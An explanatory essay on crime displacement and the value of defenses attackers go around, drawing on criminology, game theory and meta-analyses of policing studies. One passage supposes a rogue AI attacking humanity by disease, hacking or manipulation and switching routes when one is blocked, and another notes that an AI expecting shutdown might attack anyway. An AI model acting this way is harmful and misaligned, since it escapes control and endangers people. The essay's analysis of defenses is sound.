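# Channeling, Displacement and the Value of Defenses That Attackers Avoid

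## What it means for an avoided defense to have value

Displacement is the shift of attacks to another place, time, target, method or type of offense after someone adds a defense. Criminologists have studied it most closely, but it also occurs in warfare and computer security. For example, a burglar who finds a good lock on one front door may break into the neighboring house instead. The lock is then an avoided defense, one that attackers go around rather than confront. Its owner did not necessarily waste money on it, even though the street still had a burglary.

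That verdict is wrong for the owner, who still has the television. The neighbor may well have lost one because of the lock. If the burglar got in next door just as easily and took just as much, the street as a whole is no better off, and people who buy locks are paying to push burglars onto one another. But if the burglar found less to take next door, failed to get in, or went home, the street gained something from the lock even though nobody touched it.

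A route is one way of carrying out an attack, defined by its target, place, time and method, so attacking the same front door by day and by night counts as two routes. All the routes open to an attacker at a given time make up the attack surface. Fitting the lock is an example of hardening, which means making a route less likely to succeed or harder to use. The street gains the lock's residual value, which is the reduction in expected harm that a defense still produces when attackers avoid it, compared with not having it. Expected harm is the number of attacks on each route, times the chance that an attack succeeds, times the loss when it does, added up over all routes.

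Suppose that without the lock, the burglar would have an 80 percent chance of taking $1,000 worth of goods from the first house, for an expected loss of $800. Because of the lock, he goes next door instead, where he has a 60 percent chance of taking $900 worth, for an expected loss of $540. The lock's residual value is the difference, $260, even though he still attempts a burglary on the same street. If he gives up three times in ten instead of going next door, the expected loss falls to $378 and the residual value rises to $422. Residual value can also be negative, for instance if someone is home next door and gets hurt. None of these figures includes the price of the lock, so a defense with positive residual value can still be worth less than it costs.

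Dutch lawmakers set up something close to this experiment nationwide. From January 1999, builders in the Netherlands could get a permit for a new home only if the doors and windows within a burglar's reach had certified burglary-proof locks and frames. Because a home takes about two years to build after the permit, Vollaard and van Ours (2011), in *Does Regulation of Built-in Security Reduce Crime?*, compared homes completed from 2001 on with homes completed in the eight years before. Over 24 months, burglars stole from 2.15 percent of the older homes and 1.61 percent of the newer ones. After adjustment for differences in households, homes and neighborhoods, the rate was 26 percent lower in the newer homes. When the comparison covers only homes built within a few years of the change, the estimate is similar but too imprecise to rule out chance.

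The combined rate of burglaries and failed attempts barely fell, from 4.32 to 4.12 percent. Many Dutch burglars therefore tried these locks and failed rather than avoiding them, apparently because they could not tell from outside which homes had them. Vollaard and van Ours also checked whether neighbors were worse off. Among 57,422 survey respondents in homes built before 2001, burglary risk was not significantly higher where new homes made up more of the neighborhood or the municipality. That is encouraging, but it is a less demanding test than the street in the example, because about 95 percent of Dutch homes are built in batches of 20 or more, so the house next door to a new home usually had the same lock.

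### How attackers go around a defense

Criminologists usually list five forms of displacement. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Step 13*, part of a manual for police analysts, illustrates them with burglars who rob apartments. A burglar can switch from day to evening (time), move to another building (place), rob houses instead of apartments (target), pick locks instead of looking for unlocked doors (method), or switch to another kind of theft (type of offense). These forms can combine, since a new target is often in a new place and requires a new method. A switch can also fail. The Center's *Step 49* reports that when British post offices put up barriers against robbery over the counter, some robbers tried sledgehammers, without much success. Guerette (2009), in *Analyzing Crime Displacement and Diffusion*, reports that evaluators who looked for displacement found it about a quarter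 of the time, and that no form was found more than 36 percent of the time.

Some lists add a sixth entry, for new offenders who take over when the old ones go to prison or quit. Guerette calls this replacement and reserves "displacement" for changes that offenders make so that they can carry on. The distinction is useful because the two have different causes and results. When a burglar disappears and leaves a good opportunity behind, someone new replaces him and commits the same crime in the same place. A burglar who loses his opportunity and does something different instead has been displaced. A lock doesn't put burglars in prison, so it doesn't cause replacement. If a second, more skilled burglar breaks the lock, it has failed against him, but nobody has been displaced.

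The value of an avoided defense depends on where the attacks go as well as how many of them move. Barr and Pease (1990), in *Crime Placement, Displacement, and Deflection*, called some patterns of displaced crime "benign" and others "malign". Displacement is benign when the resulting crime does less harm than the crime it replaced. Robbers may turn to petty theft, or a street drug market may move from a residential block to a remote area. There may also be less crime overall, as when one district has 100 fewer crimes and the district beside it has 50 more. Displacement is malign when the resulting crime does more harm, as when car thieves who can no longer start a parked car take one from its driver by force. A defense can therefore have positive residual value even if every attack moves, or negative residual value even if most attacks stop.

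Guerette also counts displacement as benign when it spreads the same amount of crime over more victims, so that a few households are no longer victimized repeatedly. That may well be an improvement, but it won't show up in a simple total of losses. Anyone measuring it has to decide how much worse a fifth burglary is for one family than a first burglary is for another.

A defense sometimes also reduces crime among places, targets or times that it does not cover. Clarke and Weisburd (1994), in *Diffusion of Crime Control Benefits*, call this diffusion of benefits. The University of Surrey in England put a camera on a mast over its four parking lots, but buildings blocked its view of one of them. Thefts and vandalism fell from 138 to 65 in a year, and fell just as much in the hidden lot. Presumably thieves knew about the camera but didn't know which areas it covered.

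Clarke and Weisburd call that effect deterrence, and distinguish it from discouragement, in which the reward no longer seems worth the effort. Their example of discouragement is a British housing estate where burglars had been targeting the cash in coin-fed gas and electricity meters. The meters were removed only from homes that had already been burgled, yet burglary fell across the estate because burglars could no longer count on finding a meter. Both effects depend on what offenders believe, and can fade as offenders learn the facts. Drunk driving in Britain fell when the breathalyzer was introduced, then rose again as drivers learned how rarely the police stopped anyone.

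Defenders can also try to choose where attacks go. Channeling means steering attackers onto a route the defender has chosen or can watch. Barr and Pease proposed a similar idea, which they called "deflecting" crime. They treated deflection as a policy tool for producing a less damaging pattern of crime when crime cannot be eliminated.

### Where the objection came from

The argument over displacement grew up alongside situational crime prevention, the practice of reducing crime by changing the opportunities for it, such as by making a crime harder, riskier or less rewarding, instead of trying to change offenders. The practice grew out of work that began in the early 1970s at the British government's Home Office Research Unit. Ronald Clarke, who worked there, recalls that most criminologists then attributed crime to offenders' deprived childhoods, subcultures or poverty. He had come to doubt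 this after studying young people who ran away from training schools, where the school's environment and regime explained the running away better than the runaways' personalities did. In 1976 he and his colleagues published *Crime as Opportunity*, which one reviewer compared to playing with one's toes and predicted would not catch on.

Critics said that blocked crime would simply move elsewhere. According to Clarke, whether they were right depended on whether opportunity causes crime. If it does, removing opportunities should reduce crime, but if it only determines when and where a crime happens, removing them moves the crime without changing the total. Barnes, in *Defining and Optimizing Displacement*, traces the pessimistic view to "hydraulic" theories of behavior, in which offenders are all but compelled to offend and find another outlet whenever one is closed. He found hardly anyone in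 the recent literature who defended that view, and the supporters of situational prevention were stating the objection in order to refute it.

An offender who chooses freely will still switch to another crime if something nearly as good is close at hand. According to Clarke and Weisburd, displacement depends on whether other crimes offer roughly the same benefits without a disproportionate rise in risk or effort. This version of the objection is stronger than the hydraulic one, which assumes that offenders are compelled. That assumption is easy to doubt, since bank robbers have no fixed income they must reach and, like other people, can get by on less. Whether the stronger objection holds depends on the available substitutes rather than on human nature, so the answer can differ for each defense.

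Displacement is hard to measure by counting crimes. Ken Pease, whom Clarke and Weisburd quote, pointed out that if some thwarted burglars turn to robbery, some to check fraud and some to drug dealing, even total displacement would be indistinguishable from normal changes in crime rates. A study that finds no displacement may therefore have missed it. People can also see displacement where there was none. In the mid-1980s, police in Newport News, Virginia, closed a street-corner marijuana market, and some officers said the dealers had moved to a corner nearby. The Center's *Step 12* reports that when others checked, they found that the dealers on the second corner were different people who sold heroin and had been there since before the marijuana market opened.

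### Three claims and what would count against them

The case for avoided defenses can hold even if displacement is common, but it requires displaced attacks to do less harm than they would have done otherwise. There are three reasons to expect less harm, each of which could turn out to be false.

One benefit of an avoided defense is that it leaves attackers with fewer routes. The benefit depends on how many routes they had. A lock on one easy house matters much more to a burglar who has two such houses to choose from than to one who has forty. There would be no such benefit if attacks on unprotected targets rose as much as attacks on protected ones fell, and as many succeeded as before. Hardening a familiar route would even enlarge the attack surface in practice if it led attackers to find other routes they had never considered.

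The remaining routes should also be harder or riskier for the attacker, since he presumably started with the one that suited him best. Barnes gives the example of a check forger who turns to credit-card fraud and runs a higher risk of failure or arrest until he learns the trade. Displaced attackers should therefore need more time, money or attempts for each success. The claim fails if they do as well as before, or if they catch up after a few tries. Barnes notes that a defense can backfire if it forces only a small change, because offenders can then learn at their own pace and end up with a wider repertoire. A setback for the attacker also doesn't necessarily benefit anyone else. For example, a car thief who turns to robbery takes on more risk himself but also puts the driver at more risk.

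Finally, the remaining routes should be easier to watch, since guards and alarms can cover a few doors better than many. Defenders can test this by checking whether they catch a larger share of attacks, or catch them sooner, on the routes still open. They may not, because a defense can push attackers out of sight if no one has considered beforehand where they will go. When New York police sent narcotics teams into several neighborhoods in the early 1990s, dealers moved from the curb into the foyers of apartment buildings, where a passing patrol car would presumably see less of them.

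People concerned with AI safety have a similar worry about a rogue AI, meaning an AI system that pursues its own aims against the people responsible for it and outside their control. Such a system might attack with an engineered disease, by breaking into computers or by manipulating people. Defenders can prepare for any one of these, for example with air filters and vaccines against disease or with better-secured networks, but they worry that the system would then switch to another route and lose little by the change. *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, 2025) raises the possibility that it might plan well enough to find a route the defenders never thought of. Criminologists who have begun to apply situational prevention to AI agents, including Lemieux and Abouzeid (2026) in *Deviant Machines*, also expect blocked routes to produce new ones. If they are right, each new defense against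 such a system might protect humanity about as little as the lock protected the street when the burglar got in next door just as easily and took just as much.

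## Models of an attacker who can choose among routes

A simple model of the attacker's choice is enough to work out when an avoided defense has value. The value of a route to him is

p × gain − (1 − p) × penalty − cost

where p is the chance that the attack succeeds, the gain is what he gets if it does, the penalty is what he suffers if it fails, and the cost is what he spends either way. He takes the route with the highest value, as long as it beats his outside option, which is what he gets by not attacking at all.

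Suppose a thief wants goods worth 100 from a warehouse and would suffer a penalty of 50 if he failed. He knows of three ways to get them.

| Route | Chance of success | Cost | Value to the thief |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: back door | 0.8 | 5 | 65 |
| B: skylight | 0.6 | 20 | 20 |
| C: posing as a delivery driver | 0.4 | 30 | −20 |

The thief uses the back door. The owner then fits a steel door, which cuts the thief's chance of success there to 0.1 and makes that route worth −40 to him, so he switches to the skylight. The steel door is now an avoided defense, but the owner's expected loss has fallen from 80 to 60, which gives the door a residual value of 20. The thief is worse off by 45 because he is less likely to succeed, more likely to suffer the penalty, and has to spend more to get onto the roof.

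Now the owner posts a guard on the roof, which lowers the thief's chance of success at the skylight to 0.45 and the value of route B to −2.5. Every route now has a negative value, so a thief whose outside option is 0 gives up, even though he would succeed at the skylight almost half the time. In general, such a thief rejects a route when his chance of success falls below (penalty + cost) ÷ (gain + penalty), which is about 0.47 for the skylight and 0.37 for the back door.

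The guard alone would have achieved nothing, because the thief would have kept using the old back door. The steel door alone saved the owner 20, but the two together save 80. Testing each defense separately would therefore miss most of their combined value.

### When the residual value is zero or negative

If the warehouse has a second back door exactly like the first, the steel door achieves nothing, because the thief uses the other door and the expected loss is still 80. Measures against fake delivery drivers would also achieve nothing at first, since the thief wasn't going to try that. They could become useful if route C became his best option.

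The steel door can also increase the expected loss. Suppose that a thief who enters through the skylight lets in rain that ruins as much stock as he steals. Route B then does twice the harm, and sending him there raises the expected loss from 80 to 120. Residual value can be negative even when every route does the same harm. If the skylight offered a 0.9 chance of success at a cost of 40, it would be worth 45 to the thief, but he would start with the back door because it was cheaper. The steel door would then push him onto a route that works more often.

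In this model, taking away an attacker's favorite route cannot make him better off, but it doesn't guarantee that the defender gains. The defender would gain if the attacker cared only about how much harm he did, because any drop in the attacker's expected gain would then be an equal drop in the defender's expected loss. The defender would also gain if all routes took the same effort, brought the attacker the same reward and did the same harm, because his second choice could then succeed no more often than his first. Real attackers also care about effort, risk and publicity, so defenders have to check which route they will take instead.

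The attacker's choice also depends on his outside option. A thief who owes money to a violent lender might count staying home as a loss of 60. He still goes through the guarded skylight, because −2.5 is better than −60. The defenses don't deter him, but they do cut his chance of success from 0.8 to 0.45. An AI that expects people to shut it down might be in a similar position.

Attackers also differ. A thief who could sell the goods for only 60 would have used the old back door, which was worth 33 to him, but would not use even the unguarded skylight, which is worth −4. The steel door alone therefore displaces one thief and deters the other, and someone who studied only the thieves who kept stealing would see only displacement.

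### Attackers who can keep trying

The calculations so far assume that the thief makes only one attempt. If nobody punishes failure, he can try the steel door again and again. With a 10 percent chance of success each time, he has an 88 percent chance of getting in at least once in 20 tries. Each try costs him 5 and he needs ten on average, so he can expect to spend 50 to get goods worth 100. With a penalty of 50 for each failure, he could also expect 450 in penalties before he got in.

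Defenders can also stop the attempts by catching the thief. If half of his failures end in capture, his chance of ever getting through the steel door falls from near certainty to 18 percent. Making each attempt less likely to succeed only delays a patient attacker if nobody responds to his failures, but it can stop him if someone notices them and acts.

The 88 percent figure assumes that each try is independent and has the same chance of success. If the thief lacks the tool he needs, his twentieth try will fail like his first. If he learns from each failure, he may succeed sooner. A low success rate in a single trial is therefore weak evidence of safety unless the testers also know how many attempts a real attacker could make and what he would learn from them.

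### Games between a defender and an attacker

The warehouse owner reacted to the thief, but a defender can also anticipate the attacker's choice. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, economists and political scientists developed games in which a government divides its resources among possible targets and a terrorist group then chooses where to strike. *Choosing What to Protect* (Bier, Oliveros and Samuelson, 2007) analyzes a government that doesn't know how much the attacker values each target. The attacker sees the defenses, multiplies each target's value to him by his chance of success there, and picks the target with the highest result. A target's value to the attacker can differ from what the government would lose in an attack on it, so a monument might attract terrorists out of proportion to the damage they could do there.

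In an earlier account under the same title, Bier (2005) explains how a target can be "too secure". The warehouse with the leaky skylight is an example. The thief prefers the back door to the skylight as long as his chance of getting through the door is above 0.5. If the owner strengthens the door to lower that chance to 0.52, the thief still uses it, and the expected loss is 52. If the owner lowers the chance to 0.1, the thief goes to the skylight and the expected loss is 120, so the owner should refuse the stronger door even if it is free.

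That precise calculation requires the owner to know the thief's costs and gains. A government with only a rough idea of what terrorists want can't set protection just below the level at which they would switch targets, but it faces the same tradeoff. Powell (2007), in *Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources*, modeled how a defender should handle this tradeoff as a game. More protection at one site in Powell's game lowers the expected loss there and raises it at the alternative, as Mathews and Lowenberg (2012) explain in *The Interdependence Between Homeland Security Efforts of a State*. Powell solved the game with a minimax method, which makes the attacker's best remaining option as poor as possible. In the simplest case, the defender protects the most attractive site until it is no better for the attacker than the next one, then protects both together until they match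 a third.

Mathews and Lowenberg's own model is close to the warehouse example, because the attacker can choose target A, target B or no attack, and incurs a fixed cost if he attacks. The government knows only the range of attackers it may face. When it strengthens A, some attackers who would have chosen A give up and others switch to B. If every attacker in the range prefers A strongly enough, a small improvement to A's defenses changes no one's choice and only reduces the damage.

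Their model also shows which target a government should steer an attacker toward when the damage doesn't depend on how much effort he puts in. Suppose the government values A at 100 and B at 60, while the attacker values them at 100 and 90. If defenses are set so that he is indifferent between the two, his chance of success at A must be nine-tenths of his chance at B. The government's expected loss is then 50% higher if he attacks A, so it should make B slightly more attractive to him. In general, the government should divide the attacker's value for each target by its own and steer him toward the target with the higher ratio. This is a mathematical argument for channeling, but it depends on knowing how much the attacker values each target.

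An attacker who can also decide how much to put into an attack may respond to a better defense by trying harder. Mathews and Lowenberg report that in some models each side responds to the other's extra effort by increasing its own, which leaves both worse off. The defender therefore gains from the effort an attacker spends getting around a defense only if the attacker doesn't make up for it with more resources.

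#### Too many targets

Hardening is least promising when there are many similar targets. Bier considers a defender who has many equally valuable targets and no idea which the attacker prefers. As the number of targets grows, the chance of an attack on any one shrinks, but the cost of protecting it doesn't. Beyond some number, the defender should protect none of them. Bier gives the example of a technology that makes buildings of more than 100 stories invulnerable. If terrorists respond by attacking 99-story buildings, the owners of the tallest towers benefit but the country gains very little.

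The attacker, by contrast, can concentrate its effort. *Networked Multi-Resource Defense Capabilities in a General Lotto Game* (2026) analyzes a game about dividing limited resources, using "best-shot" attackers who put all their effort into one randomly chosen type of attack. The defender has to worry about whichever type it covers least well.

Defenders do better when there are only a few attractive targets, or when one measure covers every route so that the attacker gains nothing by switching. Powell's game allows for border defenses, intelligence and counterterrorist operations that protect all sites at once if they succeed. Bier likewise recommends making attacks less attractive in general, for instance through intelligence work that raises the risk of interception, or through peaceful dealings that potential attackers would lose by attacking.

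Improving the attacker's outside option can raise or lower the value of hardening. If he has little to lose by attacking, giving him a bit more to lose makes hardening more valuable, because a small obstacle may then be enough to deter him. Once he has a great deal to lose, he is unlikely to attack anyway, and further hardening is mostly a waste. Bier points out, for example, that countries spend little on defending themselves against their allies.

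#### Whether to show the defenses

The defender in Bier and colleagues' model should make its defenses public. It can always announce the allocation it would have chosen in secret, and by moving first it may steer the attacker to a less harmful target or deter him. This conclusion assumes that the defender can divide its resources as finely as it likes, that the first dollar spent on a target does the most good, and that the attacker already knows what each target is worth.

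Air marshals don't fit these assumptions, because a marshal can't be divided among several flights. When there are too few marshals for every flight, hiding which flights have one makes all flights riskier to attack. Attackers may also be unsure where the valuable things are. Bier mentions honeypots, which are decoy computers that hackers waste effort on because they contain nothing valuable. Some hackers take pride in breaking into well-defended systems, so a visible defense could attract them. A defense can also stop being secret, as when drivers learn where police checkpoints are.

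Bier suggests that occasional small or moderate attacks could be a sign of success, since the defender may have steered attackers away from something worse. But small attacks would also occur if the defenses had no effect and the attackers had never planned anything larger. Telling these cases apart requires evidence about what the attackers would have done without the defenses.

### When each household protects itself

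The calculation changes when different people own the routes, because a household gains by pushing a burglar next door even if the street doesn't. Clotfelter (1978), in *Private security and the public safety*, discussed how an individual's incentive to reduce crime can differ from that of victims as a group. Shavell (1991), in *Individual Precautions to Prevent Theft*, developed a more detailed model that separates three effects of a precaution:

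- **Diversion:** the thief goes to another house.
- **Theft reduction:** a thief who enters takes less.
- **Deterrence:** there is less theft overall, because stealing has become less rewarding.

In Shavell's model, a household minimizes p × s(x) + x, where x is what it spends on precautions, s(x) is what a thief would take, and p is the chance that a thief enters. If thieves can't see the precaution, as with a safe inside the house, the household can't change p by acting alone. It spends until one more dollar would prevent less than a dollar of expected theft. It spends more on precautions that thieves can see, such as iron bars on the windows, because these also lower p by sending thieves elsewhere.

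If households agreed on a common level of precautions, they would ignore the benefit of diversion, because a thief can't avoid iron bars by going next door if every house has them. They would count the benefit of deterrence, which a single household ignores because its own safe hardly changes how much thieves steal in the whole town. Households acting separately therefore spend too little on hidden precautions. They may spend too much or too little on visible ones, depending on whether diversion or deterrence is larger. In Shavell's example, bars on one house would almost certainly send a thief elsewhere, but bars on every house would only halve the risk of theft.

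Like residual value, these comparisons are based on victims' losses. Shavell also considers a broader measure that includes thieves' welfare and treats stolen goods as a transfer, so the social cost of theft is what thieves and victims spend on stealing and preventing it. By that measure, a safe that limits how much a thief can take does no good unless it also discourages theft. This makes some sense for a stolen television, which someone can still use, but not for a bombing, where the victims' losses aren't transferred to anyone.

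The Dutch locks were apparently hidden precautions in this sense, so they gave burglars little reason to choose the house next door. Thieves also can't see a hidden car tracker such as LoJack in advance. But owners have an incentive to advertise their hidden precautions, which takes away this benefit to the public. Shavell notes that a driver with a hidden alarm can put a sticker on the window to send thieves to other cars, although the stickers stop working if drivers without alarms can get them too.

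Visible defenses can also lead to an arms race. When one owner improves security, the risk to the other rises, so the other improves security too. Bier shows that two separate defenders generally spend more than a single defender would and end up worse off in total, even though each target is harder to attack. Deck, Foster and Song (2012), in *Alliances in Defense against an Opportunistic Opponent*, compare this to an auction in which even the losing bidders pay. An attacker who can see both defenses should choose the weaker target, so the owner who spends slightly less both pays for the defense and suffers the attack. Mathews and Lowenberg cite laboratory experiments by Cadigan and Schmitt in which people overspent on deterrence when their spending put others at risk.

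Such a race is wasteful, but some private defenses also protect others. Bier gives the example of computer security, where one person's protection can help everyone else because a virus that can't infect a machine can't spread from it. She also suggests that insurers could reduce wasteful spending on protecting buildings. An insurer that covers many buildings has less reason than a single owner to pay for a measure that diverts terrorists to another building nearby.

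### Crime hot spots that move or disappear

Displacement can arise even if nobody compares routes to pick the best one. A team including the criminologist George Tita and the anthropologist Jeffrey Brantingham studied what happens when police suppress a hot spot, a place with much more crime than its surroundings. In their mathematical model, burglars wander through a city and tend to drift toward attractive targets.

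Hao, Mily and colleagues (2026), in *Crime hotspot dynamics in residential burglary models with police response*, describe how burglary hot spots form. Each house on a grid has an attractiveness A, and a burglar there burgles it within a short time Δt with probability 1 − e^(−AΔt). If he doesn't, he moves to a neighboring house, choosing more attractive ones more often. A burglary makes that house more attractive for a while, and some of the increase spreads to its neighbors. This reflects evidence that burglars often return to the same house or try one nearby. Each burglary thus draws more burglars, who commit more burglaries, so a hot spot can form even if all the houses started out identical.

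The model produces two kinds of hot spot, which look similar but respond differently to police. A supercritical hot spot grows from small random increases in crime. An even spread of crime is unstable in these conditions, so when police suppress the hot spot, small increases nearby start to grow. In the simulations reviewed in *Statistical physics of crime* (2014), crime first forms a ring around the old center, and the hot spot then moves instead of disappearing. A subcritical hot spot forms only after a large initial shock, because small increases die out. If police break it up, it doesn't return without another large shock. Scientific American's *Fighting Crime with Math* compares it to a large neighborhood drug market, which takes complex organization to set up again.

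This could explain why the same defense removes attacks in one place and moves them in another. The outcome depends on whether a new cluster could grow from small beginnings in the surrounding area. A defender who sees only the cluster can't tell which kind it is, because both kinds have a dense center and quieter surroundings.

*Examining the Modeling Framework of Crime Hotspot Models in Predictive Policing* (2021) describes a hotspot model in which planners place a limited number of officers to minimize total crime. A small force makes the hot spots less intense but larger, while a large enough force suppresses them all. The second result follows partly from the assumption that enough officers in one place can reduce crime there to any desired level.

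Officers in that version go where they are most useful, but real police rely on reports that take time to collect. Hao and colleagues added this delay, so their simulated officers move toward places where the delayed reports show more crime. Hot spots can then move, split and merge, and crime can rise and fall in cycles. Timely information did more to stabilize crime than extra officers did. This suggests that learning quickly where attackers have gone may help defenders who hope to watch the remaining routes more than having more guards would.

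Evidence from real policing has mostly not supported the prediction that suppressed hot spots will move. Scientific American reported, when the original model was new, that nobody had observed this displacement in real life. Brantingham told Popular Mechanics that field experiments had found complete suppression much more often than displacement. He suggested that most real hot spots might be subcritical, or that physical barriers or a different local culture might keep crime from moving nearby. Either could be true, but an explanation chosen after the outcome is known can fit any outcome. To test the model properly, researchers would have to classify each hot spot before the police arrived and then see whether the crime moved.

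## Reviews that pool many crime prevention studies

Offenders have more alternatives in some places than in others, so an evaluation of one set of locks is weak evidence about how often crime moves in general. Criminologists have pooled many evaluations to get better evidence. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement* describes two early attempts. Eck reviewed 33 studies in 1993 and found little or no displacement in 91 percent of them. Hesseling reviewed 55 studies in 1994 and found that 40 percent reported none. However, Eck's "little" included any displacement smaller than the gain, so a defense that kept 100 burglaries off one street but sent 60 of them to the next could have counted as causing little displacement.

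### How often crime moves

Guerette and Bowers (2009) carried out a much larger review, *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*. They started with more than 200 evaluations of situational crime prevention measures, such as better locks, cameras and street closures. Of these, 102 contained some information about displacement or diffusion of benefits. Those 102 evaluations yielded 574 observations, with displacement in 26 percent and diffusion in 27 percent.

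An observation is a single comparison, such as whether car theft rose in the streets beside a newly guarded parking lot. An evaluator who tracked two types of crime in three nearby areas could supply six observations. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *About the Data Presented in Table 1*, two people independently checked each observation and recorded whether the evidence was "consistent with" displacement or diffusion. The breakdown by form covers 572 of the 574 observations.

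| What could change | Observations | Displacement | Diffusion of benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 23% | 37% |
| Type of offense | 140 | 26% | 16% |
| Target | 80 | 33% | 24% |
| Method | 49 | 22% | 12% |
| Time | 31 | 36% | 16% |

People often cite this review for its finding that, overall, diffusion was about as common as displacement. The totals are close only because nearly half the observations concern place, where diffusion was more common. In the other 300 observations, displacement appeared 84 times and diffusion 52 times. Some of those categories are small, and evaluators may have looked for a change of method or time mainly when they already suspected one. Still, the reassuring result is mostly about whether crime moves to nearby places, and much less about whether offenders find another way to commit it.

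Counting observations also doesn't measure how much crime moved. A defense that prevents 500 burglaries and pushes ten next door adds one case of displacement to the count, the same as one that pushes all 500 next door. Evaluations with many comparisons count for more than those with one, even though comparisons from the same project aren't independent. The Center warns that many of the studies had designs too weak for a confident answer, and that a few reported displacement or diffusion without giving data.

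The most useful result for judging whether a defense that attackers avoid has value comes from only 13 of the 102 evaluations, the ones with enough data to compare displaced crime with prevented crime. When crime moved to nearby places in those 13, the increase tended to be smaller than the reduction in the protected area.

### How much crime moves

Bowers and Johnson (2003), in *Measuring the Geographical Displacement and Diffusion of Benefit Effects of Crime Prevention*, introduced a standard way to make this comparison, the weighted displacement quotient. It requires crime counts from before and after the project in three areas: the treated area, a buffer around it where crime might move, and a control area that the project shouldn't affect. As the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Formulas for the WDQ and TNE to Measure Displacement and Diffusion* sets out, the evaluator first divides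 crime in the treated area and the buffer by crime in the control area, to remove the general trend. The quotient is then

change in (buffer ÷ control) ÷ change in (treated ÷ control)

Suppose crime falls from 200 to 120 in the treated area, rises from 100 to 110 in the buffer and stays at 1,000 in the control area. The ratio of buffer crime to control crime rises from 0.10 to 0.11, a change of 0.01. The ratio for the treated area falls from 0.20 to 0.12, a change of −0.08. Dividing the first change by the second gives −0.125, so displacement canceled an eighth of the gain. The project prevented 80 crimes in the treated area and added 10 in the buffer, for a net reduction of 70.

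A positive quotient means that crime also fell in the buffer, which indicates diffusion. A quotient between 0 and −1 means that displacement canceled only part of the gain, and one below −1 means that it outweighed the gain.

The result depends heavily on the control area. If crime there had fallen from 1,000 to 800, with the same changes in the treated area and the buffer, then without the project crime would presumably have fallen to 160 in the treated area and 80 in the buffer. The project would then have prevented only 40 crimes in the treated area and added 30 in the buffer. The quotient would be −0.75, and the net reduction would be ten crimes instead of 70.

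The quotient also makes sense only if the project worked. If crime rose in both the treated area and the buffer, dividing one increase by the other would give a positive number, which looks like diffusion. Bowers and Johnson therefore attribute displacement to a project only when crime fell in the area it targeted. They applied the method to British burglary prevention projects in *The geographical movement of a crime* (2003) and found that diffusion was more likely than displacement where burglary had fallen.

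### Reviews of police work in small areas

Guerette and Bowers left out projects that relied mainly on targeted policing. Bowers, Johnson and colleagues (2011) reviewed such projects in *Spatial displacement and diffusion of benefits among geographically focused policing initiatives*. They found 44 studies of patrols, crackdowns and similar efforts in areas smaller than a city. Sixteen had the crime counts needed for a meta-analysis, which averages effect sizes across studies and gives more weight to the more precise ones.

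Bowers and colleagues measured each effect with an odds ratio. They divided crime before the project by crime after it, then divided the result by the same figure for the control area. An odds ratio above 1 means that crime fell relative to the control area. Some studies had several possible comparisons, so they calculated one average from the most favorable comparisons and another from the least favorable.

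The favorable averages were 1.39 for treated areas and 1.14 for surrounding areas, meaning crime was about 28 percent and 12 percent lower than the trend in the control areas would predict. The unfavorable averages were 1.15 and 1.04, or about 13 percent and 4 percent lower, and the 4 percent difference could easily be due to chance. The evidence that benefits spread to nearby areas is therefore weak. There is better evidence against a large average increase in crime nearby, since even the pessimistic end of the uncertainty range for the unfavorable comparison implies a rise of only about 5 percent.

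Even so, a small percentage rise can mean many more crimes if the surrounding area is large. If crime falls 13 percent from 200 in the target area and rises 5 percent from 800 around it, there are 26 fewer crimes inside and 40 more outside. Averages of percentage changes can't show whether a project reduced crime overall unless the reader also knows how much crime each area had to begin with.

Hot spots policing, which concentrates officers on very small places with a lot of crime, has the most evidence. *Hot spots policing of small geographic areas effects on crime* (Braga, Turchan and colleagues, 2019) covers 65 studies containing 78 tests. It reports effects as Cohen's d, which is measured in standard deviations, with positive values meaning less crime. The average effect was 0.132 across 73 tests in treated places and 0.086 across 40 tests in surrounding areas. Both are small but statistically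 significant. Of the tests in surrounding areas, 29 leaned toward diffusion and 11 toward displacement. Only one, a foot patrol experiment in Philadelphia, showed statistically significant displacement, and its patrols still prevented more violent crime than they moved.

There are reasons to discount these averages. The effect in treated places was 0.200 in journal articles but only 0.060 in reports, dissertations and other less formal sources, so anyone who read only journals would overestimate it. Randomized trials also showed smaller effects (0.109) than other studies (0.171). Braga had helped run two randomized trials and one other evaluation that found hot spots policing effective, and he acknowledged that contradicting those results might be uncomfortable. The researchers who ran a large experiment in Bogotá, which found displacement of property crime, have criticized the earlier research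 for its small samples.

An average can also hide opposite results within one project. When police in Newark, New Jersey, saturated an area with patrols, overall violence fell by 30 percent relative to a control area, and it also fell in the surrounding blocks. But there were signs that robbery had moved to nearby blocks and to the hours when the operation wasn't running.

Another problem with Cohen's d is that a standard deviation among street corners isn't comparable to one among neighborhoods. Braga and Weisburd (2020) recalculated the results of 53 hot spots studies with a measure designed for crime counts, the logarithm of the relative incidence rate ratio. That ratio compares the change in crime in treated areas with the change in control areas, much as the odds ratio does.

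Braga, Schnell and Welsh (2024), in *Disorder policing to reduce crime*, used the newer measure to review 56 studies of policing aimed at problems such as public drinking, graffiti and abandoned buildings. The average effect was 0.233 in treated areas, from 54 tests, and 0.216 in surrounding areas, from 22 tests. This means crime was about 21 percent below the expected level in treated areas and 19 percent below it in surrounding areas. Braga and colleagues report reductions of 26 and 24 percent, but by their formula those percentages are how far the expected crime count exceeded the actual one.

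It would be surprising if streets that the police didn't target improved almost as much as the streets they did. The two averages come from different sets of tests, and only 30 of the 59 tests in the review looked for displacement or diffusion. Most of the studies weren't randomized, so some treated areas and their surroundings may have been improving together for other reasons. Programs that worked with residents or changed the conditions behind a problem reduced crime in treated areas, while those that relied on arrests and stops for minor offenses had no statistically significant effect.

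These three reviews aren't fully independent, because they all include the same four experiments, two in Jersey City and one each in Oakland and Lowell. Arrests may also explain part of the reductions. If police jail a burglar, crime can fall both on the street they were watching and on the next one, but this doesn't show whether he would have gone around a defense. Bowers and colleagues couldn't rule this out, although they considered it less likely because Guerette and Bowers had found similar patterns with locks and other measures that mostly don't depend on arrests.

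### Why a newer review reports more displacement

*The unintended consequences of crime prevention measures*, from CREST, a British center for research on security threats, covers all forms of displacement in literature published up to March 2021. Thirty-eight of the 69 studies that tried to measure displacement found some (55 percent), and 30 of the 33 that tried to measure diffusion found some (91 percent).

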